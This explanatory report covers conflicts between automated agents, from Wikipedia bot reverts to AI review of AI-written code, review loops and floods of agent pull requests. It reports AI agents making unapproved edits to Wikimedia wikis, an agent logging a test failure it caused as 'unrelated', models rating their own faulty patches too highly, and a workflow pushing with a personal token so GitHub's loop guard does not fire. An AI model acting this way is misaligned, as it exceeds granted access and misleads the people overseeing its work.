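Per edit, people on English Wikipedia reverted each other about forty times as often as bots did. Tsvetkova and colleagues themselves noted that the bots' higher total does not mean bots fight more than people. Counting reverts per edit also removes most of the difference between editions. Portuguese bots reverted each other almost eight times as often as German bots, but only about 1.5 times as often per edit. German bots had the lowest total of any edition, but they reverted each other twice as often per edit as English bots.

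The better evidence for fighting was the pattern of reverts over time. For each pair of accounts, Tsvetkova and colleagues kept a running score that rose by one when the first reverted the second and fell by one when the second reverted the first. The score climbs steadily if the reverts are one-sided and zigzags around zero if the accounts take turns. On English Wikipedia, 46% of bot pairs had at least one revert in each direction, compared with 9% of human pairs. Reverts between bots were typically about a month apart, and some exchanges lasted for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots designed to collaborate "may end up in continuous disagreement". When the University of Oxford publicised the study, it also suggested that people were failing to spot these problems early enough.

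### One rename and 25 reverts

Geiger and Halfaker (2017) replicated and extended the study in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, and found that most of the reverts were routine maintenance. One of their examples is Xqbot and DarknessBot, a pair the first research team had mentioned to reporters as a case of conflict. Both bots repair redirects, which are pages that send readers from an alternative title to the article.

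1. In July 2008 an editor renamed the article "Japan-United States relations", replacing the hyphen with a dash. The old title became a redirect to the new one.
2. In February 2009 a second editor added spaces around the dash. The redirect now led to another redirect, so Xqbot changed it to point directly to the newest title.
3. In September 2009 a third editor took the spaces out again. DarknessBot changed the redirect to point to the title without spaces.

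The redirect page now had the same text as before Xqbot's edit, so a search by hash counts this as DarknessBot reverting Xqbot. This one rename produced 24 more reverts within minutes because the article had many other redirects. But the two bots were running the same code for the same purpose. Any disagreement was among the editors, who may only have been following a style guide that had changed in the meantime.

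Links between language editions produced the same pattern on a larger scale. Until 2013, each article's text included a list of links to the same article in other languages. When someone renamed the English article, bots updated the link in every other edition. If someone then restored the old title, bots changed the links back, which could register as reverts in dozens of languages, one on each page that had not otherwise changed.

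This may also explain why the articles with the most bot reverts, such as those on Estonia and Niels Bohr, tended to be the same in every language. Tsvetkova and colleagues saw the overlap as a sign of fighting across languages, but one would also expect it if bots were copying each title change to every edition.

In 2013 a central database called Wikidata took over these links, and a bot called Addbot began removing the old ones. Between March 5 and March 25, Addbot reverted 146,614 edits by other bots on English Wikipedia. This was a planned clean-up that removed the main source of reverts between bots. It happened too late to appear in the first study's data, but that study's measure would have counted it as the largest bot fight on record. A chart of reverts by year therefore peaks in 2013, just as the underlying problem was ending.

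### What the replication found

Geiger and Halfaker collected 561,936 bot-bot reverts from 2001 to 2016 in articles across seven language editions. The median reverted edit had stood for 62 days. They read individual cases to learn what the bots were doing, then wrote more than 60 search patterns to sort the rest into types by edit summary, the short note that describes an edit. They checked random samples of each type against the actual changes.

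Repairs to redirects and links between languages made up 95.8% of the reverts. Another 3.5% were known fights, reverts labelled as reverts in the edit summary, or cases that the patterns could not classify. Geiger and Halfaker therefore put conflict at no more than 4% of bot-bot reverts. Their best estimate was about 0.5%. It includes only suspicious cases where the same two bots had more than one revert on a page and the reverted edit had stood for less than 180 days.

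The lower estimate may be too low. About 3,400 of the English reverts belonged to fights that Geiger and Halfaker had already identified, but only 1,722 of these met the two conditions. Some of the others may have been one-off repairs after a bot malfunctioned rather than fights. But the estimate would also miss a fight that two bots spread across hundreds of pages with a single revert on each. Edit summaries can mislead too, because they describe what a bot is supposed to do, and one faulty bot removed references under a summary about rescuing them.

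Reverts of other bots made up between 0.5% and 1% of bots' edits to articles. Even if 4% of those reverts were conflict, which is the higher estimate, conflict would account for at most one in 2,500 of bots' article edits.

The two teams also counted replies differently, which explains much of their disagreement. Tsvetkova and colleagues counted a reply on any article, and found that 46% of English bot pairs had reverted each other. Geiger and Halfaker counted only replies on the same page, and found that 93.2% of bot-bot reverts in English articles went unanswered.

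Halfaker told Wired that the bots Scepbot and RussBot were collaborating to keep redirects in order, but their revert totals alone look like a long and even fight. According to Wired, Scepbot reverted RussBot 1,031 times over three years and RussBot reverted Scepbot 906 times. These 1,937 reverts covered about 1,800 articles, so at least roughly nine in ten of the articles had just one revert.

Geiger and Halfaker were long-time Wikipedia contributors who had both worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the site, and Halfaker still did. This background helped them interpret the records but also gave them a reason to think well of Wikipedia's bots. They published their data, code and samples of the edits, so anyone who suspects bias can check their classifications.

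### The fights that were real

Geiger and Halfaker did find some real fights. One of the longest was about how to write a link. A bot called Mathbot updated lists of mathematicians every day and wrote each link in a long form that gave the name twice. FrescoBot, which ran every month or two, shortened these links, and Mathbot then restored the long form. The fight lasted from April 2010 to October 2012 and included 41 reverts, although readers would have seen the same text either way. Each bot ran on its own schedule, so neither was reacting to the other. A developer fixed the problem after someone pointed it out.

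A bug caused a faster fight in July 2016. CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies to references with dead links, but it began deleting part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT repaired the references and CyberBot II damaged them again, leading to 41 reverts on one page in four days and 396 across 15 pages. This was still slow compared with the Gemini CLI label loop. CyberBot II's developer turned the bot off, fixed the bug and restarted it.

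In another case, two bots undid each other's edits even though neither had a bug. In August 2009 Wikipedia's editors decided to rename the category for Super Nintendo games. An administrator told Cydebot to move the articles to the new category but forgot to remove an old redirect pointing the other way. RussBot followed the redirect and moved the articles back, and Cydebot moved them again. RussBot's developer noticed, removed the redirect and suggested a change to Cydebot to prevent a repeat.

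The hardest dispute to settle was between people, over which links Mathbot's lists should include. The lists linked to redirects and to disambiguation pages, which list articles with similar titles. Wikipedia's guidelines discourage such links, so other bots replaced them and Mathbot put them back. Mathbot's developer wanted the links because editors used the lists to organise their work on mathematics articles. A technical fix alone could not settle the dispute, because people first had to decide what the lists were for. After two months and 17,500 words of debate, the editors agreed that the public lists would follow the guidelines and that Mathbot would keep separate lists for editors.

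### What bot approval can prevent

Taha Yasseri, who co-wrote the first study, told the news agency Sputnik that bots came into conflict mainly because of a "lack of central supervision". In *Wikipedia bots fight* (Halfaker, Konieczny and Bayer, 2017), Halfaker objected that this explanation ignored the Bot Approvals Group, a volunteer committee that reviews bots on English Wikipedia. Many other editions have similar groups.

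Under English Wikipedia's bot policy, a bot's operator must get approval from the Bot Approvals Group for each new task. The operator describes the task and shows that other editors support it, and the group usually allows a short, supervised trial before it decides. Each bot has its own account with a named operator, who must repair any damage it causes. Without explicit approval, a bot should not make more than twenty edits a minute. Any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its approved task.

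The fights between CyberBot II and AnomieBOT and between RussBot and Cydebot happened even though all four bots had been approved. The group reviews one task at a time and could hardly have foreseen a later bug or a forgotten redirect. This supports Tsvetkova and colleagues' claim that bot owners lacked a formal way to coordinate with one another.

The policy probably did more to shorten fights than to prevent them. An editor who sees a strange revert can find out what the bot was doing, contact its operator and ask an administrator to block it. Wikipedia's editors had already noticed and resolved every fight that Geiger and Halfaker found. This is encouraging, but researchers would also have had more trouble finding a fight that nobody had noticed, and there is no similar encyclopedia without an approval process to compare Wikipedia with.

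An approval process also works only if operators apply. On October 5, 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation reported unapproved edits to its wikis by AI agents that it believes OpenAI operated. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the foundation as saying the edits were not on pages visible to general readers. Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026) reports that heavy traffic from the agents may also have contributed to a partial outage in May of a service for searching Wikidata. Administrators can block such agents once they find them, but they have no named operator to contact and no approved task to compare the edits with.

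### Reading the cases before counting them

In June 2017, several months before the replication appeared, Yasseri and his co-author Luciano Floridi defended their interpretation in *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor* (Yasseri, Floridi and Sutcliffe, 2017). Yasseri found the reverts surprising because the bots followed the same rules and shared a goal. Floridi argued that even good mechanisms need rules that promote collaboration. Yasseri and Floridi do not seem to have published a reply to the replication.

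Tsvetkova and colleagues had already written in their original paper that bots linking language editions largely determined their results, and that the conflict had probably ended when Wikidata took over the links. Their narrower claim, that well-meant bots can undo each other's work for years, is still correct, and Mathbot and FrescoBot are a clear example. But the evidence doesn't support the idea that such fights were common.

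*Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, a 2021 student project by Newcomb and Mangane, looked at edits by four busy bots during three weeks of January 2019 and found no fights between bots. Two of the bots mostly reverted themselves, because they kept updating the same lists. People often reverted a third, RonBot, because it was malfunctioning. AnomieBOT's edits were mostly reverted when one person undid another's work and removed the bot's edit along with it. Newcomb and Mangane read only small samples and counted only reverts made within 24 hours, so they would have missed a slow conflict like the one over Mathbot's links.

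Revert counts can also miss fights. The hash method detects only exact restorations of a whole page, so it may miss two bots fighting over one line while people edit the rest.

Counting reversals can therefore help find possible conflicts, but someone has to read each case to confirm one. They need to know what prompted the second action, whether the first bot then repeated its own, and whether both operators would accept the result. The same is true of GitHub's logs, where Prow's deleted comments and Dependabot's replaced pull requests would add many reversals to a count even when the bots are working as intended.

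## AI reviewers of AI-written code

Review bots that report test coverage follow fixed rules. A newer kind uses a language model to read a change and comment on its logic. If a coding agent wrote the change, the reviewer and the agent can trigger each other. The reviewer comments, the agent pushes a correction, and the push starts another review.

According to Anthropic's documentation, its Code Review service has several agents read a change at the same time, each looking for a different class of fault. A further step checks the suspected faults against how the code behaves, to remove false alarms, and the service posts the rest as comments on particular lines. A review takes 20 minutes on average.

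### How often AI reviews AI

The largest count comes from Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*. They searched public GitHub records from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 for two kinds of signature. One is fixed text that an agent leaves in a pull request or comment, such as the line in which Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) lists Claude as a co-author. The other is an account that only the vendor controls, such as `coderabbitai[bot]`. They did not treat a branch name beginning with `codex/` as sufficient evidence, because anyone can choose a branch name. Requiring one of these signatures removed 38% of their 4.56 million candidates and left 2,830,284 pull requests by identifiable agents.

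Of these pull requests, 248,641 (8.8%) received at least one AI review. The product that wrote the code also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269 (1.6% of the total). Some had both kinds of review.

Nearly all AI review of AI-written code is recent. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found 40 same-product cases and 57 cross-product cases from the first quarter of 2025, compared with 57,080 and 25,492 from the third. Many coding agents first appeared in 2025, which explains part of the growth. The fourth-quarter figures are incomplete.

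| Author of the code | Pull requests with an AI review | Reviewed by the same product | Most frequent outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot (GitHub) | 173,957 | 95.7% | Codex |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 68,848 | 54.1% | Copilot |
| Devin (Cognition) | 4,982 | 76.5% | Copilot |
| Cursor | 2,309 | 0% | Copilot |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 2,052 | 0.5% | Copilot |

Copilot reviews of Copilot-written code account for 80% of the same-product cases, so the total mostly describes one company's built-in workflow. These figures also do not show how often a model reviewed its own code, because two products can run on the same model and one product can use several models.

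The first AI review usually came within minutes. The median was 4.7 minutes for same-product pairs and 1.2 minutes for cross-product pairs, but the difference probably reflects which reviewers were common in each group. Copilot, which did most of the same-product reviews, took a median of 17.7 minutes, while Google's Gemini Code Assist took half a minute. Usable times were also missing for about two-thirds of the same-product pairs.

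Three of the four products with enough data left more comments, on average, on their own pull requests than on other agents'. Copilot averaged 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on others. Devin averaged 1.80 and 1.09, and Amazon Q averaged 8.08 and 4.94. Codex averaged about 0.9 on both. A few pull requests with very many comments account for most of these gaps, and the typical pull request differed little between the two groups. The counts don't suggest that products review their own code more leniently, although the two groups may differ in size and difficulty.

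Selvanayagam and Ghaleb had no comparison group of human-written pull requests and did not check whether any comment was correct. They collected only AI reviews, so a person may also have reviewed any of these pull requests. Their counts are minimums because they exclude agents that leave no signature.

### What the comments are worth

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human reviewers in 278,790 conversations about particular lines of code in 300 established open-source projects. Developers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI reviewers.

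The AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions, and people made 25,673. Developers adopted about 14,500 from each group, leaving about 73,000 unadopted suggestions from the AI reviewers and 11,000 from people. Some of the unadopted suggestions were still useful. In a sample of 383 that had received an answer, the developer had fixed the problem in a different way in 24.0% of cases, while another 28.7% of the suggestions were incorrect.

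Only 928 of the conversations that Zhong and colleagues studied had an AI reviewer commenting on AI-written code, and in 872 of those the same agent wrote and reviewed the code. This seems inconsistent with the tens of thousands of cases that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found. The main reason for the difference is probably that Zhong and colleagues identified agents by account name alone, so they counted code as human-written if an agent opened the pull request through a person's account. Some of the 154,469 conversations they classed as AI reviews of human code therefore probably involved AI-written code.

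When an AI reviewed AI-written code, about 31% of conversations led directly to a related code change, compared with 24.5% when an AI reviewed code classed as human-written and 47.6% when people reviewed each other. Of the conversations that AI reviewers started, 85% to 87% ended after the first comment. Exchanges between agents may still be long, because an agent can answer a comment by pushing new code instead of replying, and the reviewer then starts a new conversation on the new lines. Ten rounds of this could appear in the data as ten conversations with one comment each.

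*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang et al., 2026) examines how developers responded to comments from CodeRabbit, a widely installed AI review bot. Of the 31,073 comments that received a reply, developers accepted 36.4%, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%. They most often rejected a comment because the fault it reported did not exist, which was the case for about a quarter of all comments with replies. Of the rejected comments, 42% were valid but went against a deliberate design choice or the developer's taste.

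Only about 9% of CodeRabbit's line comments received a reply, so these rates may not hold for the rest. The rejection rate may be too high, because developers who agree with a comment can fix the code without replying, while those who disagree have a reason to reply. But it could instead be too low if developers ignored many bad comments. Acceptance was rising by about half a percentage point a month when the data ended in September 2025, so the current rate is probably higher.

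### Why related models can miss the same fault

A coding agent usually checks its work before it opens a pull request and removes the faults that its model recognises. A reviewer built on the same model then has to find the remaining faults, which are the ones that model is worst at finding.

Suppose half of the faults in a first draft are of a kind that the model notices 90% of the time, and half are of a kind that it notices 10% of the time. After the author's check, 5% of the original faults remain from the first kind and 45% from the second, so nine out of ten remaining faults are hard for this model. A reviewer with the same abilities catches

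(0.1 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 0.1) = 18%

of them. An unrelated reviewer that notices half of each kind catches 50%. On the first draft, the two reviewers would have done equally well.

Tests may not catch an agent's misreading of a requirement. If a shop offers free delivery on orders over £50 and the agent takes this to include an order of exactly £50, it may write a test with the same mistake. The test passes, and a reviewer that reads the rule the same way sees nothing wrong.

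*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a useful second reviewer needs both a different model and something outside the code to check against. A model from another company may have different weaknesses. But if it is given only the code, it can't check whether the code does what it was meant to do, and it may still miss anything that was rare in both models' training data.

A model may also rate its own work too highly. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to write patches and rate how likely each was to be correct. When models gave the rating in a new conversation, they ranked a working patch above a faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when they rated the patch in the next turn of the same conversation, and to 89% when they rated it in the response that contained it. The bias raised the ratings of faulty patches most. Telling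 a model that it had written the patch made little difference, so a project can avoid most of this bias by starting the review in a new conversation.

Models seem barely able to recognise their own code, though they may still prefer its style. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) showed five models single solutions to programming problems and asked whether they had written them. Their accuracy was 49% to 58%, little better than guessing, after correction for how readily each model said yes. When they had to choose between two solutions, most tended to claim the longer one. Claude Haiku 4.5 did prefer its own solutions in a blind comparison, but the preference disappeared once Barkhordar and Thapa removed the comments and made the variable names uniform, so it was apparently a preference for style. A reviewer could therefore favour code from a related model even if the author's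 name were hidden.

### Experiments with a second model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a different model finds different errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces (code, tutorials and talk scripts) with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude found 64 of the errors (42.7%). One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 (56.7%).

The two models still had many misses in common. Claude's review found 56 errors and GPT-5.4's found 64. If their successes had been independent, they would together have found about

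56 + 64 − (56 × 64)/150 = 96.

They found 85, so each model was more likely than average to miss an error that the other had missed. Some errors may be hard for any reviewer.

The mixed pair's advantage may also come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of the 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. On code alone, though, Claude scored higher than GPT-5.4. Song could not check the same-model reviews against the models' raw output. More importantly, Claude was instructed to plant the errors, so they may not be ones it would have made and overlooked on its own. The experiment measures how much two reviewers' findings overlap, which is only part of the argument about shared blind spots.

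Such results can also be fragile. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) used planted defects in eight cases, and its result disappeared after a statistical correction for measurements that were not independent.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested review on natural errors and gives a different impression. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, running in Codex, each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems. Each model then reviewed both sets of drafts and returned a final program for each draft. Neither could run code during the review.

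| Writer | Reviewer | Drafts that passed | Fixed in review | Broken in review | Passed after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 83 | 26 | 5 | 104 |
| Codex | Codex | 83 | 21 | 6 | 98 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 3 | 3 | 106 |
| Claude | Codex | 106 | 3 | 13 | 96 |

Codex repaired 21 of its own 33 failed programs, so it could recognize most of its own failures. Claude repaired 26 of the same 33. Of Claude's ten failed programs, each reviewer repaired three. The reviewer's ability seems to have mattered more than whether it was a different model from the writer, and Codex did substantial damage when it reviewed Claude's programs, most of which were already correct.

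The set-up probably exaggerates that damage because every reviewer had to return a complete program, which makes rewriting more likely. A review bot on GitHub usually comments instead, and the tests run afterward. Xiang and colleagues also tested only one pair of models, on short, self-contained problems.

Shared blind spots are still plausible, and Song's overlap figures support them, but neither experiment justifies choosing a weaker reviewer just because it is different. For most projects, a strong reviewer that starts in a new conversation with the written requirements is probably the better choice.

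### When a correction makes things worse

A review also has to lead to a good correction. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes three agents working in sequence. The first wrote a patch, the second commented on it, and the third acted on the comments. The average test score across the tasks did not change significantly.

Imbue, an AI company, then took 15 patches that already passed every test. The reviewer raised issues with eight of them, mostly missing tests, and one of the eight failed after the third agent had worked on it. The reviewer had asked for more tests of a colour conversion. The third agent, which ran on the weaker model Claude Sonnet, added them but also changed how the code rounded numbers. An existing test then failed, and the agent logged the failure as unrelated to its changes.

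Longer comments made this more likely. Sonnet changed an average of 46 lines when given the reviewer's full explanation and 19 when given a summary. Claude Opus, a stronger model, changed 11 and 9 lines respectively. Telling Sonnet that it could skip any issue it was unsure about prevented its worst failures.

Each correction is new code, and a reviewer can find new faults in it. If the reviewer always finds something to mention and the agent always acts on it, each round triggers another (a loop gain of 1), as with two bots that answer every comment. Later rounds may also be less useful than the first. In Song's experiment, a second review in the same conversation scored significantly lower than a single review in a new one.

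### Bob's duplicate requests

In March 2026, a coding agent called Bob posted more than 45 review requests in six hours to Greptile, an AI review bot that starts a review when a comment mentions it. *How I Debugged My Own Spam* (Bob, 2026) traces the requests to several separate faults.

Bob's monitoring script checked GitHub for the number of requests already on a pull request and posted a new request only if there were none. GitHub sometimes rejected the query because the script had sent too many queries. The script then recorded the missing count as zero and posted another request. One pull request received 34 requests in four hours.

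The script ran every 30 minutes, which would explain only about eight of those 34. GitHub events could also start a session, so several sessions were probably working on the same pull request.

Bob changed the substitute value from 0 to 99, so that a failed query would prevent a request. About four hours later, eight more duplicates appeared on another pull request. This time the queries had worked, but two sessions were running at once:

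| Step | Session A | Session B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks GitHub for existing requests and gets 0 | |
| 2 | | Asks the same question and gets 0 |
| 3 | Posts a request | |
| 4 | | Posts a request, relying on the answer from step 2 |

This is a race condition, meaning that the result depends on which program acts first. Both sessions followed the rule, and both answers were correct when GitHub gave them. The problem was the gap between checking and posting. GitHub made the gap longer because a new comment takes a moment to appear in queries, so session B could have checked just after step 3 and still got 0.

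The main fix was a lock file that a session must hold while it checks a pull request and posts to it. A second session that finds the lock taken gives up. The script also looks for an eyes emoji, which Greptile adds to a request within about ten seconds. A short gap may remain, because session B could take the lock two seconds after session A posts and releases it, before either the comment or the emoji is visible. Holding the lock until the emoji appeared would close that gap, although a lock file on one machine doesn't block sessions on another.

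The same mistake with failed queries then turned up in a second part of the script. A separate program was also posting requests without the repaired check. Most of the requests had been unnecessary because Greptile reviews new pull requests automatically.

The last fault occurred when Greptile acknowledged a request on one pull request but never reviewed it. After 20 minutes, the script treated the acknowledgement as out of date and asked again, repeating this until it had posted seven requests in all. This happened without a failed query or a second session. A rule against answering other bots would not have helped, because the missing review triggered the repeat requests. Bob now stops after three requests without a review.

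According to Bob's account, a person named Erik reported the first incident and later asked why the agent was requesting first reviews at all. Yet Bob credits the agent's monitoring of its own output with catching all the incidents. When the account was published, the repaired system had run for about 14 hours without a duplicate, which is a short test for a fault that depends on timing.

### Claude Code's replies to itself

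Claude Code can watch a pull request, act on review comments and post replies. In August 2026 a user reported that it had been treating its own replies as new review comments. Mercer, in *Claude Code Keeps Replying to Its Own PR Comments?*, describes the cycle:

1. A reviewer comments on the pull request.
2. Claude Code changes the code and replies through the user's GitHub account.
3. The monitor picks up the reply and passes it to Claude Code as new feedback.
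4. Claude Code tries to act on the reply and posts another one, which returns the cycle to step 3.

The user saw this happen four times in one session, across two pull requests. It resembles the OpenJDK notice that triggered itself, but checking account names can't solve it, because the replies appear under the user's name. A rule that ignored that name would also ignore comments the user wrote themselves.

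Each automated reply ends with a fixed line saying that Claude Code addressed the comment. Mercer suggests telling Claude Code to stop whenever it finds that line at the end of a comment. Because the comment has started the model by then, this prevents another reply and a needless code change but doesn't save the cost of that run. Mercer is a pen name used at a company that sells tools for agents. The account relies on one user's report, and it is unclear how many others had the problem.

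A separate account would make the agent's replies easier to filter. Claude Tag, a newer Anthropic product that takes requests through Slack, opens pull requests under its own GitHub identity.

### What guards prevent and what they block

Coding agents and the projects that use them now have several defences against such loops, but each also stops some exchanges that a project might want.

| Guard | What it prevents | Useful exchange it blocks |
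|---|---|---|
| Ignore all bots | Loops that start with a comment from a recognised bot account | The agent does not fix real faults that a review bot finds |
| List of permitted bots | Loops with any bot not on the list | A new security scanner gets no response until somebody adds it |
| One request per commit | Several reviewers each starting a separate correction of the same code | A late finding has to wait for the next commit |
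| Limit on rounds | Endless review and correction | One more round might have finished the work |
| A person makes each push | New reviews of the agent's code while nobody is watching | The agent cannot get its corrections reviewed overnight |

Devin, a coding agent made by Cognition, ignores comments from bots by default. An administrator can let it respond to named bots, which the documentation recommends for most teams, or to all bots, which the documentation warns may cause infinite loops. The default also covers Devin's own review service, so if the service finds a fault in a pull request that Devin wrote, Devin can leave it unfixed until a person steps in or changes the setting.

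The one exception is that Devin always responds to a bot comment containing the words "lint check failed", meaning an automatic check has found a problem with the code's style or form. This lets Devin repair simple failures without any setup, but it could get stuck in a loop if every repair fails the check again.

Devin recognises a bot by its GitHub account type or by a name ending in `[bot]`. If Claude Code replied to one of Devin's pull requests through its user's account, Devin would treat the reply as a human's, and the default setting would not stop the two from replying to each other.

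*Autonomous PR Review Loop*, from the AgentArmy project, describes a workflow with several safeguards. Someone must first add a label to the pull request. Findings from three permitted review bots then go to Claude, which corrects the code and pushes it for another review. The workflow sends at most one request per commit and hands the pull request to a person if faults remain after three rounds.

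Limiting requests to one per commit keeps corrections from multiplying. If three bots reviewed every push and each review led to its own correction and push, one push would lead to three, then nine, then 27, a loop gain of 3. Combining the findings into one request lowers the gain to at most 1, and the round limit then ends the chain.

AgentArmy needs these limits because Claude pushes with a personal access token, so that GitHub's own loop guard does not stop the next review.

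The workflow's test for when to stop is less reliable. It treats a comment as resolved once the line it refers to has changed, even if the correction is wrong. At least one bot must have reviewed the latest commit, but it need not be the bot that found the fault. The label `review-loop:done` therefore shows only that no bot has an open comment, and a project that automatically merges code with that label could merge the fault.

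Two of the guards may also conflict. The workflow makes only one request for each version of the code, so if Claude answers without making a commit, the workflow as described would wait for a new commit and never reach the third round. According to AgentArmy's documentation, however, the round limit should catch such cases. Alerting a person after an hour without a commit would cover this.

The open-source project Shelf puts a person into every round instead. According to Shelf's *PR Review Loop*, its agent checks each bot's finding against the current code, commits fixes for those that are still valid and replies to the bots, but leaves the push to a person. The review bots can't see the fixes until they are pushed, so the agent's commits can't start another review on their own. This slows the project somewhat, and it only protects the code if the person reads the changes before pushing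 them.

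## Mass pull requests from coding agents and the automated response

The coding agents described so far mostly worked for the project they were changing. Others send pull requests to projects whose maintainers have never dealt with the agent or its owner. Some projects now face a pull request storm, a burst of automated pull requests larger than their people or test machines can handle, and several have responded by automating their defenses.

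### From 17 million to 110 million a month

*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) reports, citing a news article, that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub in June 2026. The figure is probably from March, since the podcast AI & I gives 17 million for "March alone" in its description of an interview with Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer.

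GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), counts 110 million pull requests in September that began with an agent's draft, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That was about six times the March number, which fits a March count of 17 or 18 million. Agents' share of all pull requests rose from 17% to over 40% in the same six months.

Many of these pull requests were welcome. At GitHub's October conference, the developer Willison (2026) recorded another figure of 220 million merged pull requests a month. If the agents' 110 million pull requests were at least 40% of the total, people and other bots opened at most 165 million. Even if all of those were merged, agents opened at least 55 million of the merged pull requests, or half of what they submitted. This is a rough minimum, since some September merges began as August pull requests. GitHub's totals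 also generally include private repositories, where agents mostly work for the people who will review their changes. Willison's own agents open most of the changes to Willison's projects.

Outsiders can see only a small share of the pull requests that coding agents open. Amplifying (2026), which tracks pull requests that carry an agent's signature, counted about 138,000 per weekday across six products, or roughly 4 million a month. Most of the rest are probably in private repositories or come from agents that leave no signature.

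The load affects even projects that receive no agent pull requests. GitHub logged 7.38 billion commits in September, more than five times the number a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports that the company added 4 million processor cores and 160 petabytes of storage during the year. Campbell (2026) reports in *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* that a new traffic peak in August caused "capacity failures" that led to an outage. GitHub is now rebuilding its code storage to handle up to 35 times as many writes. Smith (2026) points out in *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math* that tests and human reviews still have to keep up.

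### DataFusion's fall

In January 2026, a contributor to the query engine Apache DataFusion proposed a higher limit for Dependabot. By the fall, the project was limiting outside contributors. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) reports that it had about 300 open pull requests over the summer and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October.

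One account opened twelve pull requests in under three hours. Several accounts sent pull requests to more than 20 repositories within 30 days, and some submitted over 500. Lamb, who helps maintain DataFusion, thinks most of the people behind these accounts meant well and had given an agent a short prompt such as "find and fix bugs in open source projects".

Lamb used to treat a pull request as evidence that its author had made the effort to learn the project, and felt that the author deserved a review. That reasoning fails when the author has put in less effort than the review will take.

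The test machines also fell behind. Jobs had always started within a minute or two, but on some days in the fall they waited more than seven hours. DataFusion made four changes:

- It limited contributors without write access to three open pull requests, not counting drafts.
- It added an instruction to its AI policy asking agents to open pull requests only with meaningful human oversight.
- It used a script to label accounts that submitted many pull requests, and closed theirs quickly if they ignored review comments or answered with unedited agent output.
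- It moved contributors' tests to their own forks, where they use the contributors' allowance of machine time.

The last change had the clearest result, bringing the wait for tests back to minutes. The number of open pull requests was still rising on December 1.

Lamb also began asking authors to clarify changes that were hard to follow. One pull request shrank from more than 1,200 lines to 191 before the project merged it. It became useful only after several rounds of a maintainer's attention.

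### What maintainers label as slop

Maintainers often call low-value generated contributions "AI slop". Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular, long-established GitHub projects for pull requests with terms such as "slop" or "ai spam" in the title or a label. After removing false matches, they were left with 1,786 pull requests opened between July 2024 and July 2026.

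Maintainers flagged only a few pull requests a month until the middle of 2025. They flagged 50 of those opened in October 2025 and 342 of those opened in May 2026. The number then stayed about level, at 327 for June and 335 for July.

Projects merged 11 of the 1,786 flagged pull requests, or 0.6%, compared with about 85% of pull requests in a large study from before AI coding tools. The comparison is partly circular, because maintainers usually apply the label when they are rejecting a pull request. More surprisingly, the typical flagged pull request was the same size as in the older study, with a single commit and two changed files. Maintainers typically closed the flagged pull requests in about six and a half hours.

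Contributors disclosed using AI in 13.9% of cases, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked. The rest were not necessarily hiding it, because the study relies on maintainers' judgment and some of the pull requests may have been the work of inexperienced people.

Raskin and colleagues also recorded why maintainers and bots flagged or closed each pull request. Some had several reasons. These were the most common:

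| Reason | Given by maintainers | Given by bots |
|---|---|---|
| None stated | 439 | – |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | – |
| Made no sense to the maintainer | 122 | – |
| Looked AI-generated | 117 | 54 |
| Added nothing of value | 92 | – |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 | 79 |
| Author's profile | 82 | 12 |
| Duplicated an open pull request | 76 | – |
| Lacked evidence of testing | 67 | 10 |

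The paper says that most of the pull requests got no explanation, but the 439 it counts are only about a quarter of the total. Two projects account for most of those 439 and for 42% of the whole sample: Transformers, a machine-learning library from Hugging Face, and Click, a Python tool for building command-line programs.

These counts do not measure how much AI-written code projects receive. Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any flagged pull requests, which Raskin and colleagues treat as a minimum, since other projects may close unwanted contributions silently or use different words. DataFusion's label, `Prolific Author`, for example, contains none of the search terms. But part of the rise may have come from the word "slop" becoming more popular. The counts also exclude good agent-written pull requests that maintainers merged without comment.

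### Limits, closures and vouching

In February 2026 GitHub gave projects a setting that turns pull requests off. In June it added a limit on how many open pull requests each user without write access can have, with an exemption list for trusted people. CodeRabbit quotes Camilla Moraes, a GitHub product manager, describing the problem as "AI Slop at Scale".

Limiting the number of open pull requests per account works against somebody who opens twelve in a night, but does much less when the pull requests come from many people. The 454 flagged pull requests in Transformers came from 298 authors, and the 291 in Click came from 256. With a limit of three per account, the 298 Transformers authors could still have had 894 open at once.

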